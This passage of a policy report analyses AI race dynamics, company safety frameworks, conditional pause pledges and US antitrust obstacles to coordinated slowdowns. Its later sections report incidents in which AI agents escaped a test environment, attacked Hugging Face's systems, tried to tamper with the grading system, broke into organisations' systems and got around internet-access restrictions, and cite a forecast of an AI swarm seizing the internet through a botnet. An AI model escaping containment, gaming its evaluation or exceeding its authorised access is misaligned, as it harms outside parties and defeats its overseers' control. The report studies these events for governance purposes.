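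O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted the pledge to spread the benefits of AI, but it would also weaken the incentive to race by shrinking the prize. If it lowered *x* from 12 to 9 without changing the other payoffs, it would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But the pledge covers only money, so it would not reduce the power or prestige of building AGI first. Courts might also struggle to collect from a company that had become richer than most states.

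OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. Its for-profit company capped what investors could earn, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The 2025 restructuring abolished the caps, so investors now have more to gain from winning the AI race.

### What a public promise is worth

Defenders of the merge-and-assist clause can reply that a promise can matter even if no court would enforce it. OpenAI made this one publicly, so breaking it would damage the company's reputation, and employees or directors who wanted to stop could appeal to it. In the stop-or-race game, a loss of reputation that lowered the payoff from racing by more than 1 would make a company stop even if its rival raced.

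The restructuring offers some support for this view. OpenAI's critics could hold the company to the Charter it had published seven years earlier, and the attorneys general made the company keep it published. Without it, the critics would have had to ask for a new promise from a company that by then had far more to lose.

But a broken promise damages a reputation only if people can recognise the breach. OpenAI can say that no rival is close enough, careful enough or ahead of it, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this. It also left the clause out of its 2026 principles with little visible penalty beyond some critical press coverage. The clause has not prevented enmity towards Anthropic, the rival that seems most likely to qualify. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes a bitter rivalry between the two companies that may have hastened the boom in generative AI.

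OpenAI could make the promise harder to break by letting an independent panel judge whether its trigger has been met, as it once agreed with Microsoft to do for AGI. It could also negotiate the terms of assistance with likely rivals in advance, including the share its investors would receive. Both steps would be easier while the outcome of the race is still uncertain, since a company that believes it is about to win has little reason to agree to either.

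## Company safety frameworks and conditional pledges to pause

OpenAI's Charter promise would restrain the company only when a rival was about to win. A safety framework is a company's written policy for its own models, so it can take effect much earlier. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards a model with that capability would need. It then promises not to train or release such a model until the safeguards are ready. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

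### How separate promises could slow a race

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its only rival, and each would need six months to build the safeguards for a dangerous model. If only the leader has promised to pause until its safeguards are ready, the rival catches up after four months, keeps going, and is two months ahead when the leader resumes. If the rival has made the same promise, it also pauses for six months when it reaches that capability. The leader then keeps its four-month lead, and both companies build the safeguards without negotiating with each other.

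A company that finishes its safeguards sooner can also resume sooner, so competition gives it a reason to invest in safety work. Anthropic (2026) describes a related hope, a "race to the top" in which companies adopt each other's policies and governments later turn them into law. A pledge to pause is also easier to make while the dangerous capability is still years away. In the stop-or-race game, publishing the pledge should make rivals more confident that the company will stop, and the embarrassment of breaking it makes racing less attractive.

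These benefits depend on each company setting a meaningful threshold, testing its own models honestly and not weakening the policy when following it becomes expensive. A developer without a framework has no threshold at which to stop. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), argued that good frameworks would make a pause more likely, but did not consider voluntary ones a substitute for regulation.

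### Anthropic's promise of 2023

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its model Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but pose no real risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

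Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. It would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as computing power. It aimed to design the tests with a sixfold safety margin, so that training could stop before a model became dangerous. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

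The 2023 policy made almost no allowance for rivals. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not treat its own model as less dangerous just because other companies' models posed the same danger, since doing so could start a "race to the bottom".

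Anthropic reversed this position in the second version of the policy, in October 2024. In a new footnote, which it kept in the May 2025 version, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little to the existing risk. If it did, it would have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act. Few people seem to have noticed the footnote, and many continued to regard the pause as a firm commitment.

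Anthropic also dropped a smaller promise. In 2023 it promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, but in March 2025 it gave up the general rule of defining each level before reaching the one below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a May 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of retreating from its first policy.

The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company could no longer argue convincingly that its newest model would not help novices make biological weapons, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky says he believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Karnofsky had helped METR, an organisation that tests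 AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of such policies, and later joined Anthropic. He is unsure whether this safeguard deserved so much effort. Anthropic built it at what it considers a reasonable cost, so its promise to pause had not yet been tested by a safeguard it could not afford.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. The new policy lists some measures that the company will take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. It presents more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will follow on its own only in certain circumstances. An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes three situations in which rivals' conduct determines what the company must do. The table adds a fourth, which the appendix leaves open.

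| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
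| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

People who fear an AI race worry most about the fourth situation. Anthropic has not promised to pause in that situation, but it may still choose to, as it made explicit in an April 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026). The first two promises also apply only to models powerful enough to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The July 2026 version still has an appendix on competitors.

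Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started with strict requirements, which the company could relax if rivals were careless. After the rewrite, the company starts with looser requirements and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

In an assurance game, the starting point can decide whether everyone stops or everyone races. If all the leading companies had the old policy, each would stop at the threshold unless it saw another continue. If they all had the new policy and none was ahead, each would continue until it had strong evidence that the others were being careful. They could all prefer to stop together and still race, because none would have promised to stop first.

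### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic gave a collective action problem as its main reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

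Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND found that protecting a model against theft by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky expected that meeting such standards could require pausing for several years, and Anthropic's leaders thought the company had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

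The thresholds had also turned out to be vague. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but longer studies did not show that the risk was high. Karnofsky argues that if Anthropic had stopped during this period, governments and rivals would probably have thought it was raising a false alarm.

If crossing a threshold triggers burdensome requirements, a company has a reason to deny that it has crossed it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed the entry-level researcher threshold from its policy. The lowest remaining threshold for automated research was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

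Karnofsky disagrees that a framework should bind a company to stop. He says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that it is bad for careful developers to slow down when others won't. He also doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's official reason. If rivals would race whatever Anthropic did, the company loses little by promising to be careful when they are, but the promise will also do little to slow them.

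Critics worried about Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge and what it implied for other promises. Williams and Freund say the decision makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with an unacceptable level of risk. They also expect that if Anthropic admitted to such a risk in a report, it would attract much less attention than a pause. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken them. Williams and Freund also argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

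Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, though a LessWrong commenter asked where he had said beforehand that he didn't.

Williams and Freund became more favourable as they studied the rewrite, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it is continuing despite the risks, even though the company mostly assesses itself. The case for the rewrite is strongest if the old promise was already empty. But nobody can know whether it was,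 because Anthropic never reached the point where it had to either pause or break its word.

### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar exception. The company tracks dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

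OpenAI attached four conditions to this provision in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision at the time.

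A company that promises only to be more careful than a careless rival may not have to do much. Suppose its safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 2. The company could lower its own score to 3 and still be the more protective of the two. A promise to always stay two points ahead would be stricter, but the company's standard would still depend on the least careful developer.

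The danger of weakening a safeguard depends on how the risks from different companies combine. If a terrorist can already get the same help from a rival's model, a company adds almost no risk by weakening its safeguard against providing that help. But each new system adds to the risk that a developer loses control of its own system, because each can fail separately.

Suppose each of five developers would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in this way if it cut its safeguards. After the first does so, the second adds only 9 percentage points to the total risk and the fifth only 6.6, so each can say that it adds less than the one before. But together, the last four raise the total risk from 10 to 41 per cent. OpenAI's third condition should stop it from taking part in such a sequence if OpenAI judges its own contribution strictly.

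### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

Governments tried to make company promises more uniform at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, but only one of the six leading Chinese developers counted earlier, Zhipu, signed.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments make no exception for a company racing a careless rival. Anthropic's new policy and OpenAI's adjustment provision therefore seem to conflict with the commitments both companies signed, though each company sets its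 own threshold and could change it.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to METR, but the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had not. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none of the companies specified a capability at which it would pause development, though such a commitment is the part of a framework that could stop a race. The grades measure what companies wrote, so a company with a vague framework may behave better than its grade suggests.

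Companies' conduct is harder to check. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. No body had the authority to settle the dispute, and the signatories had not agreed on any penalty.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to an association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. These six did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. The members develop common guidance on testing and frameworks, and in March 2025 they announced an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying capabilities. Sharing this information could help them agree on where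 a threshold lies. But the Forum doesn't inspect its members or rank them for their chief executives, as INPO does with nuclear plants, and no regulator backs it with the power to close a dangerous project. As a way of enforcing promises, it is closer to the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's conditional offer of 2026

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

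No laboratory announced a pause in response to the March 2023 open letter calling for one. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he set up xAI to compete with OpenAI. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the leading company may have partly complied. But OpenAI had not promised to keep holding off, and its rivals could not check whether it was, so they could not safely stop too.

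Three years later, Anthropic centred its own proposal on verification. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, the company warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software, and that engineers there were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

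Some headlines presented the essay as a call for an immediate pause, but Anthropic asked for the *option* of one. It attached several conditions:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree.
- Each would need to be able to verify that the others had actually slowed down or stopped.
- The checks would have to prevent a bad actor from using the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

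Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if verification systems existed and the other leading developers could prove that they were doing the same. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes this passage with some mockery. Anthropic also said that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would work with others on the verification systems.

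In the stop-or-race game, the statement means that Anthropic would stop if it knew its rivals had. A company has that preference in an assurance game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by saying the same thing, since it could race after encouraging its rivals to stop. Anthropic also gives up nothing by making the statement while nobody can meet the conditions, and it wrote that it *expected* to pause, which is weaker than a promise. Paying for verification research is better evidence that a company would stop, because a company that planned to cheat would have less reason to help develop ways to catch cheating.

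Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, argued that Anthropic did not really want a pause and was using the idea to promote its expected share sale. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, mocked the company for warning of disaster and racing anyway. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports both replies and a more sympathetic one from the political economist Andrew Hall, who thought the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed not long ago. Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* compares the plan to a very complex form of arms control and expresses doubt that the race can slow down. The comparison seems fair, because once the condition includes developers in several countries, an understanding between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google cannot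 satisfy it, and inspectors would need access that only governments can grant.

### The pauses companies made alone in 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer without waiting for anyone else. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Reuters reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI had recently discovered that its own agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face. It wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also suspended part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, with the model's most powerful cyber abilities restricted. This is roughly how a framework is supposed to work, though the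 delay lasted only weeks and OpenAI decided when to end it.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped external cybersecurity tests, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering the training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of an updated Astra that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

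No rival said that it was slowing down because OpenAI had. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, days after OpenAI's broader pause. Release dates are imperfect evidence, because companies finish most of the training well before a release and could have slowed later work without saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused to fix problems with their own systems and had not asked anyone else to pause. A rival that had not found the same fault in its own models had no particular reason to stop, especially if it wanted to overtake them.

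## The 2026 attempt to slow down together, and antitrust law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused separately, each for its own models. In September the heads of four American developers said publicly that AI progress should slow down, which raised the question of whether the companies could slow down together. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, even for a good cause. Anthropic's chief executive asked the government for an exception, and within a week customers sued all four companies, claiming that they had already made an illegal agreement.

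### The Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could exploit weaknesses in software. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the American law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents, roughly 95 per cent of them running that model, escaped from the test's closed environment. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also tried to tamper with the system that graded the test.

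Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and that the agents got out through a configuration error. The attack is therefore poor evidence of how OpenAI's products behave. But nobody had told the agents to attack an outside company, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong inside a developer, where unreleased models run with fewer restrictions. Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that OpenAI might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

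Employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition about competitive pressure, on 28 July. Fortune (2026) reported that it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. It did not yet call for a slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Some signatories wanted more than the petition asked for. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that people had to coordinate to survive it.

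### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio objects that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at this forecast.

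Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these faults, so he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger with another year or two. Training would continue during that time. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it.

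His plan has three steps, the last of which is coordination with authoritarian governments. The other two concern companies in democracies.

In the first step, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Banks offer a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside them. A company can take this step without its rivals' consent, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development.

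In the second step, the companies coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight describes one form this could take, a checkpoint. A model that could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, for example, would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer could release it or develop it further. The companies could also limit three ingredients of a new model:

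- the amount of training compute;
- the nature and structure of training runs;
- the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

Compute is the easiest of these to count, but a cap on it restricts companies less as algorithms improve. If better algorithms double what developers get from each chip every year, a company can double its effective compute annually under a fixed cap. The use of AI to improve AI is much harder to measure, because the same model may fix routine bugs and design training methods. Only someone inside the company could tell how much of the research the model was doing. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs, as Aditya Sinha noted in The New Indian Express.

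Amodei knew that the second step was legally difficult. He suggested that the government could mediate between the companies or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. He also wrote that regulating all American frontier developers would be most effective, because the rules would apply even to those unwilling to cooperate.

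### Who agreed, and to what

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

None of this committed the companies to the second step. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) says the other executives endorsed "variations" of it. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could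 keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would leave out most of what Amodei wanted, because an unreleased model can still help build its successor, and it can still escape from a test, as one of OpenAI's did in July.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them, although his chief scientist had signed the July petition. Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

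President Trump rejected the plan and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Chinese state media objected that Amodei wanted to hold China back. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

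The most detailed American reply came from David Sacks, the chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that the two companies were the frontier, so they didn't need anyone's permission. He also said they had commercial reasons to slow down, since customers want reliable products and courts can hold a company liable for a damaging cyberattack by its models. He told them to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

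Sacks has a point, because a company may lawfully slow down on its own and see whether its rival follows, though it risks losing its lead while it waits. He added that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it", but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement without a waiver.

Liability is also a weak deterrent against very large disasters. Suppose a company worth 1.5 trillion dollars runs a 1 per cent risk of causing 10 trillion dollars of damage. The expected damage is 100 billion dollars, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is only 15 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk, even though spending up to 100 billion would be worthwhile for society. Liability works better for smaller accidents, and the European Union is moving towards it, with strict product liability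 rules that start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. Whoever sues must show that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. A company that slows down alone has made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply to it.

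Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, looking at an agreement's purpose and history and weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing, bid-rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output, as illegal *per se*, and condemn them without considering any justification. A coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products. If a court called it a bare restriction of output, the companies would lose however dangerous their models were (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

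Even if the companies persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, their main argument could still fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that such competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally benefits the public, so the engineers could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition was harmful in their profession.

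Developers who argue for pacing say that competition makes them spend too little time on safety, which is uncomfortably similar to what the engineers said about bridges and buildings. Felstead, an antitrust researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, nevertheless thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers.

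The companies could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Supreme Court repeated that limits on output are ordinarily illegal *per se*, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams cannot offer a game without agreeing on some rules. The case helps AI companies only a little, since each can sell a model without its rivals' help.

The companies would face less antitrust risk if they agreed to invest jointly in safety research and let each company set its own timetable. Holland & Knight notes that a court would view that promise very differently from a promise to slow down together. But the agreement would then no longer control the pace of AI development.

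Even companies that might win an antitrust case may prefer not to risk one. A plaintiff who wins collects three times the damage suffered. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $2 worth of service a month for a year, the damage would be $480 million and the companies would owe $1.44 billion. The largest developers could choose to pay that if they feared a catastrophe, but a court could also order them to end the agreement.

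Legal risk also changes the stop-or-race game from the beginning of this report. Let *L* be what each company expects to lose in court if both stop. Stopping together is then worth 10 − *L*, and a company should stop only if the probability that its rival will stop is above 1/(11 − *L* − *x*), where *x* is the payoff from racing alone. If *x* is 9, an *L* of 0.5 raises the required probability from one in two to two in three, and an *L* of 1 leaves no reason to stop even when the rival is certain to. If *x* is 2, stopping together remains worthwhile until the expected loss reaches 8. Antitrust law therefore deters cooperation most when racing alone is worth nearly as much as stopping together.

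### The features that make a pause work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing, which Felstead considers the most developed plan of its kind. It works as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
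4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme comes in several versions. The table compares three of them with a legal duty to stop, which Felstead also discusses.

| Version | What makes a company stop | Legal risk in Felstead's view |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because the companies have no agreement |
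| A shared auditor | Each company's own contract with the auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate |
| A pausing agreement | The companies' promises to each other | High, because a court may find it illegal *per se* |
| A statute | The law | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

With the shared auditor, no company promises its rivals anything directly. But when one company's model fails a test, another company has to stop work, much as it would under a direct agreement. A judge may care more about this effect than about who signed which contract.

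Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause effective also help prove an unlawful agreement. A written commitment lets each company rely on the others, but a plaintiff can use it as evidence of the agreement. A company that stops after receiving notice of a rival's failed test can hardly claim that it decided independently. Verification produces records of what each company was supposed to do, and a penalty for racing shows that the companies meant to enforce the agreement. If the companies remove these features to reduce the legal risk, each has less reason to believe that the others will stop.

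Embedded evaluators avoid much of this difficulty as long as they report only on the company that admitted them. Holland & Knight notes that embedding them needs no coordination between competitors. The antitrust risk would grow if evaluators at one company could trigger a pause at another.

### The class action

On Friday 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, to slow down, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They trace the coordination to the July petition, in which employees wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally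 slow" development.

The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it could "kill us all" if companies control its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs object when competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a complaint that closely follows the reasoning in the engineers' case. They do not object to a company that slows down alone, or to companies that ask the government for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes.

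The plaintiffs' hardest task is to show that the companies agreed to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required more than evidence that competitors had acted alike. Three executives publicly praised an essay, but none of them named a limit, a date or a penalty, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. The petition is also weak evidence, because the Supreme Court has let competitors lobby the government together since 1961, even for rules that would reduce competition. But public statements can be part of an agreement, and the companies may have said more to each other in private.

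The companies' best defence against the lawsuit is that they never agreed to slow down. Arguing this convincingly would also give the public less reason to rely on their endorsements of pacing.

SpaceXAI tried to split off its part of the case and move it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this in October, according to Koenig (2026) in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company leave. The ruling did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement or whether an agreement would have been illegal.

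### Requests for guidance and an exemption

In 2026, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce federal antitrust law, opened a public inquiry into how competitors may work together. Several respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidelines would reassure companies, but they would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, who can bring their own cases. A waiver that the administration issued without Congress would not bind them either.

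Companies already have some protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government in advance pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Holland & Knight considers this protection partial. It is better suited to companies that want to do safety research together than to companies that want to agree to do less capabilities research.

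In October AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration saw the request as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. No exemption appears to have followed. Altman had said in September that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start giving the public more confidence. OpenAI can bring in embedded evaluators without either, but it is doubtful that companies could agree on shared limits on training that way.

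Felstead thinks a statute would be the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at specified thresholds, the companies would not need to agree with each other, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear. He does not want to give AI companies a general exemption from antitrust law, because competitors could use it to cover ordinary collusion.

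### Whether pacing would create a cartel

Critics who suspect a cartel also make an economic argument. Il Foglio describes embedded evaluators as a way to raise rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden it can easily afford, then asks the government to impose it on everyone. The economist Bruce Yandle called coalitions that support a regulation for both moral and commercial reasons "Bootleggers and Baptists", because Baptists wanted to ban the sale of alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers wanted the ban for profit. Il Foglio describes Amodei as both Baptist and bootlegger.

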